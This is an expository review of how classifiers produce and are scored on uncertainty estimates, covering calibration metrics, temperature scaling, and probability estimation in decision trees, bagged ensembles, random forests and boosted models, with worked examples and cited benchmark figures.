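# Uncertainty estimates built into decision trees, Bayesian neural networks and deep ensembles, and how they have been benchmarked

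## What an uncertainty estimate is and how it is scored

A classifier is a machine learning model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a medical scan. An uncertainty estimate gives the probability that the assigned label is right. The sensible next step often depends on this probability. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a car that relies more on its other sensors when confidence in a reading of the road is low, and a hospital that passes a doubtful scan to a doctor. Much of the later work builds on this paper.

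A built-in uncertainty estimate comes from the model that makes the prediction. Other estimates come from a separate component that monitors the conditions of use and estimates how often the model errs in them. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, call these in-model and outside-model estimation. They note that decision trees supply a built-in estimate without extra work, while researchers have had to extend neural networks to get a good one, usually with Bayesian neural networks (which put a probability distribution over the network's weights) or deep ensembles (several networks trained separately). They object that both extensions require a lot of computation and come with no statistical guarantee, though they develop an outside-model method themselves.

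Built-in estimates for classification generally start from class probabilities, one number for each possible label, summing to one. A neural network with K classes ends in K unbounded scores, or logits, and the softmax function converts them:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax function turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the first label, and that label's probability, 0.67, is the model's confidence. The formula doesn't ensure that the model is right 67% of the time when its confidence is 0.67. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet misclassified, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

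### Noise in the data and ignorance about the model

A probability of one half can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the question about the word. Uncertainty from noise or ambiguity in the data, as with the coin, is aleatoric, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Uncertainty about which model is right, as with the word, is epistemic, and more data could reduce it. A single prediction can involve both. A weather forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate is itself doubtful.

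The source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who must act on a prediction immediately. It matters when they can collect more labelled examples or decline to act, because new examples can reduce only the epistemic part.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Suppose two classes overlap when length is the only measurement. The overlap then counts as aleatoric, because collecting more lengths will not separate the classes. Adding a second measurement, such as weight, may separate them completely. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, conclude that the division is a modelling convention and not a property of the data, because the same variability can be aleatoric or epistemic depending on the features and the class of models.

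Given several models, one can put numbers on the distinction. The usual tool is entropy, which measures how evenly a set of class probabilities is spread:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and for two classes it cannot exceed 1 bit. For any set of models looking at the same input, whether the members of an ensemble or samples from a Bayesian network, it obeys an identity:

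entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

Disagreement here is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between each model's prediction and the average prediction. Information theorists call it mutual information. Researchers usually treat the left-hand side as total uncertainty, the average entropy as its aleatoric part, and the disagreement as its epistemic part.

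If one model predicts (0.9, 0.1) and another predicts (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits are disagreement. If both models instead predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are the same, but the disagreement is zero. Someone who sees only the average can't tell these two cases apart. With a single network, there is no other prediction to compare with, so the disagreement is always zero, however unusual the input.

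The identity itself is not disputed, but the interpretation of its terms is. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that the total depends only on the average prediction. They also consider a learner that knows nothing, which one might represent by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The epistemic term should then be at its largest, but it is only about 0.28 bits. It is a full bit for a learner that has narrowed the probability down to either 0 or 1, with each equally plausible. The aleatoric term averages over models that may all be wrong, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise. People can usually train only five to ten networks, so both terms are also estimated from a small sample. The epistemic term does measure how much the trained models disagree, but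 the identity alone does not justify calling that disagreement epistemic uncertainty.

### Calibration and the scores

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of all the predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80% should be right. Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test set, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share the same value. The standard remedy is to put predictions of similar confidence into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin and weights the gaps by the number of predictions nₘ in the bin out of n in all:

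ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Others use bins that each hold the same number of predictions, and the choice changes the results somewhat.

Two older scores don't use bins. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the true label, encoded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. Both are averaged over the test set, and lower is better.

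Suppose a two-class model makes ten predictions at confidence 0.9 and seven of them are right. The calibration gap is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The Brier score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 for each right answer and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 for each wrong one, which averages to 0.50 over the ten. The NLL is 0.105 for each right answer and 2.303 for each wrong one, which averages to 0.76. The same ten answers would have scored as follows at other stated confidences.

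| Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

All three columns are lowest at 0.7, the true success rate. The Brier score penalizes 0.9 and 0.5 equally, since both are off by 0.2, while NLL penalizes overconfidence more and grows without limit as confidence in wrong answers approaches 1. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) list this as a drawback of NLL in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a benchmark also cited as Snoek et al. (2019) after its last author. They say that NLL can put too much weight on very small probabilities, and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

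Brier scores from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers define the score the same way. The definition above adds up the squared errors over all classes. Ovadia and colleagues divide that sum by the number of classes, which would turn 0.50 and 0.42 into 0.25 and 0.21. With a thousand classes, the division makes the scores a thousand times smaller. For two-class problems, some authors count only the squared error in the positive class's probability, which also gives half the full sum, as *RCProb* (2026) notes.

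### Why ECE alone is not enough

The Brier score and NLL are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when every other report has a worse expected score. According to *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026), Winkler and Murphy defined proper scoring rules in 1968, with the Brier and logarithmic rules among their examples.

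For two classes a line of algebra shows why the Brier score qualifies. If an answer is right with probability q and the forecaster states c, the expected score is

2[q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c²] = 2(c − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on c, and the term before it is zero only when c = q. With q = 0.7 and c = 0.9, the sum is 0.08 + 0.42, which is the 0.50 in the table. The 0.08 comes from overstating, and the 0.42 would remain even if the forecaster reported c = 0.7.

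ECE, by contrast, can be zero even for a useless model. Suppose half the inputs in a test set belong to each of two classes. A model that ignores its input and always outputs the base rates, (0.5, 0.5), is right half the time and has an ECE of zero. A second model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 on every input and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is also zero. The second model has a better Brier score (0.18 against 0.50) and a better NLL (0.33 against 0.69).

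The incentive to misreport gets worse on finite test sets. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A model that always predicts 0.5 has an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while a model that predicts each true probability exactly has an unbinned ECE of at least 1/3, because no two predictions coincide and the formula compares each with a single outcome of 0 or 1. They also prove that replacing all of a model's predictions with their average never raises its calibration error, on ECE or on the other measures then known. The measure they propose for yes-or-no outcomes splits the range of predictions at a random point, squares the total error on each side and averages over the possible splits, which removes the reward for misreporting.

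The proper scores have a weakness of their own as measures of calibration, because they mix it with something else. The Brier score breaks down into

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

where uncertainty depends only on how common each class is, resolution measures how far the model separates inputs with different outcomes, and reliability is the calibration error proper. For the useful model just described the sum is 0.50 − 0.32 + 0. A network can therefore lower its Brier score by becoming more accurate while its calibration stays poor, which is why *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) finds such scores of limited use for measuring calibration directly. It also cites earlier work in which different proper scores ranked the same models differently. A comparison that gives ECE with neither Brier score nor NLL, or the reverse, leaves out something a reader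 needs.

### Shifted inputs and foreign inputs

All these scores depend on the test data. An ordinary test set consists of examples held out from the same source as the training data. Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Ovadia and colleagues test two forms of shift, which need different treatment.

In one form of distribution shift, the inputs change but the labels still apply. A blurred or rotated photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog, so accuracy, ECE, Brier score and NLL keep their meaning. We expect accuracy to fall as the blur increases, and with a good uncertainty estimate, confidence would fall to match. In benchmarks, however, calibration has mostly worsened.

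In the other form, the inputs belong to none of the classes the network was trained on, as when a network trained on only ten kinds of animals and vehicles is shown house numbers. These are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs in the full sense. No label the network can give is right, so none of the scores above can be computed. Experimenters instead check whether confidence is low and entropy high, or whether an uncertainty estimate ranks OOD inputs above familiar ones. The usual summary of such a ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).

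A method that does well at one of these tasks may not do well at another. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A single ordinary network was highly competitive at refusing the inputs most likely to be misclassified, but several methods, including deep ensembles, clearly beat it at picking out images of a quite different kind.

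### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Neural networks can become overconfident even though most classifiers are trained to minimise NLL, a proper score. Guo and colleagues attributed this in 2017 to the loss being computed on the training data. A large network can learn to classify nearly every training example correctly, after which training lowers the loss further by raising the network's confidence. Multiplying all the logits by ten, for example, moves each correct prediction closer to probability 1. That confidence is justified on the training data but too high on new data, where the network still makes mistakes.

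Their evidence came mostly from image networks of the time. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer LeNet, a 1990s design, had an ECE of 4.85%, while a far more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%. During part of the training of a similar ResNet, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation (less of a penalty on large weights) were all associated with poorer calibration, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown cause. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, still consider overfitting a plausible reason for poor calibration, but think the full explanation is more complicated because theoretical work on simpler models finds that calibration does not steadily worsen as parameters are added.

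Guo and colleagues popularized a remedy called temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single positive number T before the softmax. A T above 1 brings the class probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. The method leaves the network's weights unchanged and uses the T that gives the lowest NLL on validation data kept out of training. In the example of the ten predictions, a confidence of 0.9 corresponds to a difference of 2.20 between the two logits, and a confidence of 0.7 to a difference of 0.85. NLL is lowest at 0.7, so the fitted T would be 2.20 / 0.85, or about 2.6.

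Dividing the logits by a positive number does not change their order, so the predicted labels and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. They also note that if the validation set contains no errors, the fit drives T towards zero and every confidence towards 1. When the validation set is small, this makes overconfidence worse.

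This simple method worked remarkably well, cutting the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26% and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that fits a whole matrix of numbers instead of one, overfitted the validation set and raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%. But temperature scaling applies the same T to every input. With two classes, it cannot even change which predictions rank as more confident than others, so it does not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Guo and colleagues also assumed that validation and test data came from the same distribution.

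Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested recent image models on ImageNet and found them underconfident rather than overconfident on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. As the researchers corrupted the images more heavily, the ECE of the recent models without temperature scaling fell. Temperature scaling then made calibration worse. At the heaviest level of corruption, the ECE of a model called EVA was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

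*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) had already described this fall in ECE and attributes it to initial underconfidence rather than robustness. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so an underconfident model becomes better calibrated as shift increases, until it passes the correct level and becomes overconfident. Such a model is well calibrated at only one strength of shift, and it is worse calibrated on unshifted data than it need be.

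## How decision trees and forests produce class probabilities

A decision tree gets its class probabilities by counting training examples, without logits or a softmax function. The tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above 140, and the results lead each input from the root down to an end point, or leaf. The proportion of each class among the leaf's training examples becomes the probability of that class for every later input that reaches the leaf. If 90 of a leaf's 100 training examples are positive, a new input that reaches it gets a 0.9 probability of being positive.

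A learning algorithm grows the tree from the top. It starts with all the training examples in one group, tries many possible tests, and keeps the one that leaves the groups least mixed. Then it repeats the search inside each group. Entropy is a common measure of mixing. For example, if half of 100 patients are sick, the entropy is 1 bit. A test on blood pressure might split them into a group of 40, 35 of them sick, and a group of 60, 15 of them sick. The two groups have entropies of 0.54 and 0.81 bits, and their weighted average is 0.70. The algorithm chooses this test if no other test gives a lower average.

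Another common measure, the Gini index, equals 2q(1 − q) for two classes when a share q of the group is positive. This is also the expected Brier score of a forecast of q when the true probability is q. Each useful split in a tree grown on the Gini index therefore lowers the tree's Brier score on the training data, but this improvement may not carry over to new data.

### What is wrong with the raw counts

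Decision trees have a long record of classifying well but estimating probabilities poorly. In *Improved Class Probability Estimates from Decision Tree Models*, Margineantu and Dietterich attribute this to three faults.

The class shares in a tree's leaves lie too close to 0 and 1 because they come from the same examples that the algorithm used to choose the splits, and it chose splits that separated those examples. Labels decided by a fair coin are an extreme case. If the examples all have different features, the algorithm can keep splitting until each leaf contains only one class. The tree then makes every prediction with a confidence of 1.00 but is right half the time on new data. Its Brier score is 1.0, while a model that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.5.

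Splitting also leaves few examples in each leaf. Suppose the true probability of the positive class in a leaf is 0.8 and five training examples reached it. The chance that all five are positive is 0.8⁵, or 0.33, so about a third of such leaves would give a probability of 1.00. With 50 examples, the chance would be about 1 in 70,000.

The remaining fault is that every input in a leaf gets the same probability. Margineantu and Dietterich imagine a leaf for patients with blood pressure above 160, of whom 90 in 100 have heart disease. A patient at 161 and a patient at 250 both get 0.9, although we would want a lower probability for the patient at 161.

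Smaller leaves reduce this last fault but worsen the shortage of examples. In *Random Forest Calibration*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) show this trade-off by splitting the expected Brier score into three parts: noise that no model can remove, a grouping loss from giving one number to inputs whose true probabilities differ, and a calibration loss from getting that number wrong. In their small artificial example, the noise is 0.35, and the other two parts depend on how far the tree grows.

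| Tree | Grouping loss | Calibration loss | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One split | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.38 |
| Split until every leaf is pure | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

(The parts in the last row are rounded.) The largest tree has a higher grouping loss than the tree with one split because calibration pools all inputs with the same predicted probability, whichever leaf they fall in. A tree with only pure leaves can output only 0 and 1, so it has two groups however many leaves it has.

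Because of this pooling, a calibrated tree can also be wrong in every leaf. If two equally common leaves both give a probability of 1/4, but the true shares are 0.1 and 0.4, the tree is still calibrated because the true shares average 1/4.

### Smoothing the counts

There are two direct ways to deal with a leaf that has too few examples. One is to report how reliable its estimate is, for instance with a bound on the leaf's error. The other is to make the estimate less extreme, and this is the one that Provost and Domingos (2003), in *Tree Induction for Probability-Based Ranking*, studied. The usual method is the Laplace correction. For a leaf with n examples, k of them in the class of interest, and C classes in all, it replaces k/n with

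p = (k + 1) / (n + C)

The corrected probability is what the raw share would be if one extra example of each class had reached the leaf. With two classes, if a leaf holds five examples of the same class, the probability of that class falls from 1.00 to 6/7, or 0.86. If the leaf holds 50, it falls only to 51/52, or 0.98, because the two imaginary examples are a much smaller fraction of the total. In Bayesian terms, the correction is a prior belief that all classes are equally likely.

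That belief is a poor one when a class is rare. The m-estimate lets the user choose both the starting probability b and its weight m, measured in imaginary examples:

p = (k + m·b) / (n + m)

The Laplace correction is the special case of the m-estimate with m = C and b = 1/C. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probability Estimates from Decision Trees and Naive Bayesian Classifiers*, recommend the m-estimate for trees, with b set to the base rate, the class's share of the training set. In their main dataset, a charity's mailing list, about 5% of people donated. For a leaf of five people with no donors, the Laplace correction gives 1/7, or 0.14, almost three times the base rate, even though the leaf contains no evidence for a higher rate. The m-estimate with their value of m = 200 gives 10/205, or 0.049. For a leaf of five donors, the Laplace correction gives 0.86 and the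 m-estimate gives 0.073.

The Laplace correction adds the same amount to every class's count, so the most common class in a leaf keeps the highest probability and the predicted label does not change. An m-estimate with an uneven base rate can change the label as a side effect, as in the last pair of numbers.

Smoothing also improves how a tree ranks inputs. Without it, a pure leaf with 2 examples and a pure leaf with 200 both give a probability of 1.00, so the tree can't rank one above the other. The Laplace correction ranks the larger leaf higher. Ferri, Flach and Hernández-Orallo measured this effect with unpruned trees on 50 datasets in *Improving the AUC of Probabilistic Estimation Trees*. They scored the trees by AUC (short for AUROC), here a measure of how well the probabilities rank positive examples above negative ones. The Laplace correction raised the mean AUC from 79.3% to 85.0%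 on the 25 two-class datasets and from 88.4% to 90.5% on the 25 with more classes. An m-estimate with equal starting probabilities and m = 4 did no better.

Ferri and colleagues then proposed m-branch smoothing, which also uses the rest of the branch. It starts at the root and smooths each node's estimate towards that of the node above it. Suppose a branch has 50 positives out of 100 at the root, 16 out of 20 at the next node and 3 out of 3 in the leaf, and m is fixed at 4. The estimate is 0.50 at the root, (16 + 4 × 0.50)/24 = 0.75 at the middle node and (3 + 4 × 0.75)/7 = 0.86 in the leaf. The ordinary m-estimate, which ignores the middle node, would give 0.71. The actual method uses a larger m near the root, where the counts are larger. Nielsen (2012), in *MOB-ESP and other Improvements in Probability Estimation*, first presented in 2004, notes that the method improved ranking somewhat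 but that its inventors did not directly test the error of the probabilities.

### Pruning, smoothing and bagging compared

An algorithm that splits until every leaf is pure fits noise in its training data, so most tree programs grow a large tree and then prune the branches that do not seem to improve accuracy. Provost and Domingos argue that pruning is a main reason why trees estimate probabilities badly. Along with splits that fit noise, it removes splits that separate examples with different class probabilities but the same predicted label.

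Suppose a node contains 100 examples, 75 of them positive, and a split would divide it into two leaves of 50 examples, one with 45 positives and the other with 30. Both leaves would predict "positive", so the split leaves the number of errors at 25, and a pruning rule based on accuracy will remove it. But the split also replaces a single probability estimate of 0.75 with estimates of 0.9 and 0.6. If the sample proportions are the true ones, this lowers the expected Brier score from 0.375 to 0.33.

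Provost and Domingos demonstrated the effect on artificial data with one feature and two overlapping bell-shaped classes. The smallest tree with the best possible accuracy splits once, where the curves cross, so it can output only two probabilities. They trained C4.5, a standard tree program, on 100,000 examples, and it found roughly this tree. They then turned off all pruning and used the Laplace correction, a combination they call C4.4. Its estimates followed the true probability curve closely.

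In the charity data, only 5% of people donate, so a tree that always predicts "no donation" is 95% accurate. C4.5 pruned its tree to a single leaf, which is useless for deciding whom to write to.

On real data, though, Provost and Domingos found much weaker evidence against pruning. They took 25 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection, and randomly split each one 20 times, with two thirds for training and one third for testing. They also tried bagging, which draws many random samples with replacement from the training set, grows a tree on each, and averages the trees' class probabilities. The table shows how many datasets had a higher or lower AUC after each change.

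| Change | Better | Equal | Worse | Mean change in AUC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the Laplace correction to a pruned tree | 21 | 2 | 2 | +1.7 |
| Then switch off pruning | 13 | 3 | 9 | +0.2 |
| Add bagging to a pruned tree with raw counts | 24 | 1 | 0 | +7.3 |
| Add bagging to an unpruned tree with the Laplace correction | 23 | 2 | 0 | +5.3 |

With the Laplace correction, turning off pruning made no statistically significant difference. Provost and Domingos suggest that two effects cancel out, because the extra leaves of an unpruned tree follow the true probabilities more finely but each leaf has fewer examples. They expected the advantage of unpruned trees to grow with dataset size, which fits their artificial example of 100,000 points. There is also a theoretical reason to expect unpruned trees to rank examples better. According to Sulzmann and Fürnkranz's *Probability Estimation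 and Aggregation for Rule Learning*, Hüllermeier and Vanderlooy showed in 2009 that replacing a leaf with a subtree can only raise the AUC on the training data. That result does not automatically carry over to test data.

Bagging had by far the largest effect. On a dataset of hepatitis patients, the AUC was 64.3% for the ordinary C4.5 tree, 68.4% with the Laplace correction, 76.7% with pruning also switched off, and 84.0% with bagging added. On average, bagging raised the AUC of C4.5 by 7.3 points but its accuracy by only 2.8. One reason is that averaging over many trees smooths the jumps in probability between leaves. Two inputs that share a leaf in one tree will probably fall into different leaves in some of the others, so their average probabilities differ.

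However, the AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so squaring every probability would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. Provost and Domingos say that they did not study calibration, but they cite a comparison on 14 datasets by Bauer and Kohavi, who measured the squared error of the probability given to the true class. This error fell from 10.7% for unpruned trees to 10.0% with the Laplace correction and 7.5% with bagging, which suggests that the gains were not only in ranking.

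### When the number itself matters

Zadrozny and Elkan needed calibrated probabilities, not just a ranking, to decide which past donors a charity should write to. Each letter costs $0.68, so the charity should send one only if the probability of a donation times the expected amount exceeds $0.68. The probability must therefore exceed 0.068 for an expected gift of $10, and 0.034 for a gift of $20. A person who ranks lower may still be worth writing to if the likely gift is larger.

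Zadrozny and Elkan handle small leaves with curtailment. An input moves down the tree but stops before it would enter a node with fewer than v training examples, where they set v to 200. Its probability estimate is the class share at the node where it stopped. Pruning removes all the branches below a node together, whereas curtailment can close one branch and leave its sibling open, so it discards only the unreliable estimates.

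The training set had 95,412 records and the test set had 96,367. The Brier score here is summed over both classes, and the profit is what the charity would have earned by following the estimates.

| Method | Brier score | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned tree, raw counts | 0.10211 | $10,538 |
| Laplace correction | 0.10090 | $12,601 |
| m-estimate | 0.09557 | $13,897 |
| Curtailment | 0.09535 | $14,190 |
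| Curtailment and m-estimate | 0.09525 | $14,741 |
| Bagging and Laplace correction | 0.09812 | $10,190 |
| Bagging and curtailment | 0.09515 | $14,502 |
| Base rate for everyone | 0.09602 | $12,252 |

Predicting the base rate for everyone gave a better Brier score than the unpruned tree, with or without the Laplace correction. The differences in Brier score look small because most of the score is noise. Predicting the 5% donation rate for everyone already gives a score of about 0.095. The differences in profit are much larger. All these results come from a single split into training and test data, which Zadrozny and Elkan acknowledge makes it hard to judge statistical significance. They repeated the comparison on a second dataset and the methods ranked similarly, although the Laplace correction gave a slightly worse Brier score than raw counts.

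The results for bagging differ from those of Provost and Domingos, but the two studies used different scores and very different data, so they don't directly contradict each other. Bagged trees with the Laplace correction overfitted badly, with a Brier score of 0.070 on the training data and 0.098 on the test data. Adding bagging to curtailment helped slightly on the charity data and hurt slightly on the second dataset. Zadrozny and Elkan leave the reason open. Averaging removes errors that differ from tree to tree but not errors that all the trees share, and the Laplace correction pulls every tree's estimates towards one half even though the base rate is one in twenty.

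Margineantu and Dietterich found a similar shared error even with balanced classes. They drew 1,000 training examples from two overlapping bell curves and averaged 30 unpruned, Laplace-corrected trees. The averaged estimates ranked the test points almost perfectly by true probability, but they all lay between 0.3 and 0.7, while the true probabilities ran from 0 to 1. A user acting on any probability above 0.2 would have acted on every case. The Laplace correction partly caused this narrow range, because it gives a pure leaf of two examples a probability of 0.75, but removing it made the ranking noticeably worse.

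Their alternative, the bagged lazy option tree, is grown separately for each input at classification time and includes only the branches that input would follow, so each test can suit the input's neighbourhood. The method keeps several of the best tests at every node instead of one, follows all of them, and averages the resulting leaf shares without Laplace correction. On the artificial data, these estimates covered the whole range from 0 to 1 and clustered around the correct values. They were also noisier, and points with nearly the same true probability could get estimates more than 0.2 apart.

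Margineantu and Dietterich then compared the two methods on 16 real datasets. They invented many sets of penalties for the possible mistakes and checked which method's probabilities led to decisions with lower total penalties. The option trees won more often on every dataset except one about lung cancer, and were the clear winner on nine. However, they must grow new branches for each prediction, which makes them too slow for some uses.

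Nielsen looked for a way to improve bagged trees with less computation. Each tree's random sample, drawn with replacement, leaves out about 37% of the training examples. Margineantu and Dietterich had tried to estimate the leaf shares from these left-out examples alone but found too few of them. Nielsen instead added them to the examples already in each leaf, which increases the counts by about 58% and adds data that was not used to choose the splits. Across 20 two-class datasets, with 128 trees in each ensemble, the change significantly lowered the squared error on 11 and raised it on one.

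Nielsen combined this with random selection of features and dropped the Laplace correction. Putting the correction back made the squared error significantly worse on 15 of the 20 datasets and better on none. Averaging many different trees already makes extreme estimates less extreme, so a correction that helps a single tree can move an ensemble's estimates too far from 0 and 1.

### Random forests

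A random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, is an ensemble of bagged trees with one more source of variety. At each split the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features. The forest's class probabilities are the plain average over its T trees:

p(x) = (1/T) · Σⱼ pⱼ(x)

Each tree in a forest can contribute either the class shares in its leaf or a single vote for the most common class there, and the resulting probabilities can differ greatly. If the true probability is 0.7 and every tree has a large leaf in which 70% of examples are positive, averaging the shares gives 0.7, but every tree votes "positive", so voting gives 1.00. Zadrozny and Elkan mention this problem, crediting Margineantu, and explain that votes measure how uncertain the learning method is about the label rather than the probability of the class.

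When the trees grow until their leaves are pure, the two versions give the same probabilities, because every leaf share is 0 or 1. The default forest in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, has 100 trees with no depth limit and allows leaves with a single example, so its probabilities are in effect vote shares. These can still be reasonable, because each tree contributes the label of one or a few training examples near the input. The selection of examples varies randomly from tree to tree, so the average approximates the class share around that input.

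Researchers have often described forests as well calibrated without testing this systematically. Shaker and Hüllermeier did so in 2025 for two-class problems, starting with artificial data for which they knew the true probabilities. Going from 5 trees to 50 and then 500 brought the estimates closer to the true probabilities. Greater depth did not always help. With two features and two overlapping classes, a maximum depth of 4 gave better estimates than 2 or 8. The default forest did worst when the classes overlapped heavily and there were few features. In those cases its probabilities were too extreme, and using five times as many trees did not fix this. With more features, the trees became more varied and the problem shrank.

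They then used 30 real datasets to compare three forests with seven methods of correcting a forest's probabilities. The forests were the default one, one with 500 trees, and one whose settings they had tuned by cross-validation. Some of the correction methods fit a curve from predicted to observed probabilities on separate data, much as temperature scaling does for neural networks, though most of these curves are more flexible. Others, including curtailment, change the trees or their averages.

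No correction method consistently improved on the forests. On the Brier score, the best group included all three forests, curtailment and one other method, with no significant differences among them. On ECE, the best group was the tuned forest, curtailment and Venn-Abers calibration. Most differences in ECE were not significant, though, and Shaker and Hüllermeier already had some reason to doubt ECE from their results on artificial data. They conclude that tuning a forest works at least as well as correcting it afterwards, and that adding trees does about equally well on real data. All of these tests used held-out data from the same source as the training data, so they don't measure how well a forest stays calibrated under distribution shift.

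Correcting each tree before averaging is a worse idea. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite two 2021 studies in which this sometimes left the ensemble less well calibrated than one with no correction. Averaging moves estimates towards the middle, so the average of well-calibrated members can be underconfident.

Studies disagree about whether the Laplace correction helps forests. An earlier study by Boström found that it could harm a forest's accuracy, AUC and Brier score, which agrees with Nielsen's results for bagged trees. Shaker and Hüllermeier found a significant benefit, mainly on NLL and ECE. The studies probably disagree partly because of the scores they used, since the Laplace correction rules out the zero probabilities that can make NLL infinite.

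### Disagreement among the trees

The entropy identity for ensembles applies directly to a forest, with the disagreement among its trees as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Shaker and Hüllermeier proposed this use of random forests in a 2020 paper. It requires almost no extra computation, since the forest has already computed every tree's probabilities.

The result depends heavily on how the leaves turn counts into probabilities. Suppose ten trees each place an input in a leaf with a single training example, and the example is positive in seven trees and negative in three. With raw counts, each tree predicts a probability of 0 or 1, which has zero entropy. The average prediction is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and all of that entropy counts as disagreement between the trees. This would happen even if the labels were coin tosses, where the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric.

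With the Laplace correction, the same ten leaves give probabilities of 2/3 or 1/3. The average probability becomes 0.57 and the total uncertainty 0.99 bits, of which only 0.07 come from disagreement between the trees. The epistemic share has fallen from 100% to 7%, though the trees and the data haven't changed. A forest's epistemic uncertainty therefore means little unless we also know the minimum leaf size and the smoothing.

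Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors of the sum so far. The leaves hold amounts to add to a score instead of class shares. If the trees' contributions for an input add up to 1.4, the model converts this to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or 0.80. Comparing the individual trees would not measure epistemic uncertainty, because a late tree contributes only a small correction to the earlier ones.

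Malinin and colleagues (2021) instead treated a whole boosted model as one member of an ensemble. Their method trains several boosted models with different random choices, averages their probabilities, and applies the same entropy identity to them. This multiplies the computation needed for training. They also proposed the virtual ensemble, which needs less computation because it trains a single boosted model and uses its predictions after different numbers of trees as the members. These members share most of their trees, so they are less independent than models trained separately.

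### Inputs beyond the training data

None of these methods changes how a tree handles an input far outside its training data. Each test compares a feature with a threshold, and the algorithm places thresholds within the range of values in that data. Once a feature's value is above its largest threshold, raising it further doesn't change the result of any test, so the input reaches the same leaf as long as its other features stay the same.

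In the heart disease example, the leaf for blood pressure above 160 has no upper limit. If no patient in the training data had a reading above 250, a reading of 300 still gets a probability of 0.9, and so does a typing error of 2,500. Smoothing doesn't correct this, because it depends only on the training counts in the leaf, which are the same whether the input is 161 or 2,500.

Averaging over trees doesn't help either, because the average also stops changing once a reading passes the highest threshold in every tree. Suppose the highest blood pressure thresholds in three trees are 158, 160 and 171, and the leaves beyond them give 0.88, 0.90 and 0.96. For a reading of 165, the third tree still uses an inner leaf. If that leaf gives 0.85, the average is 0.88. Above 171 the average is 0.91, and it is the same at 180, 300 and 2,500. The disagreement among the trees also stays the same. This is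 true too of boosted trees, whose score is a sum of leaf values that have all stopped changing, and of ensembles of boosted models.

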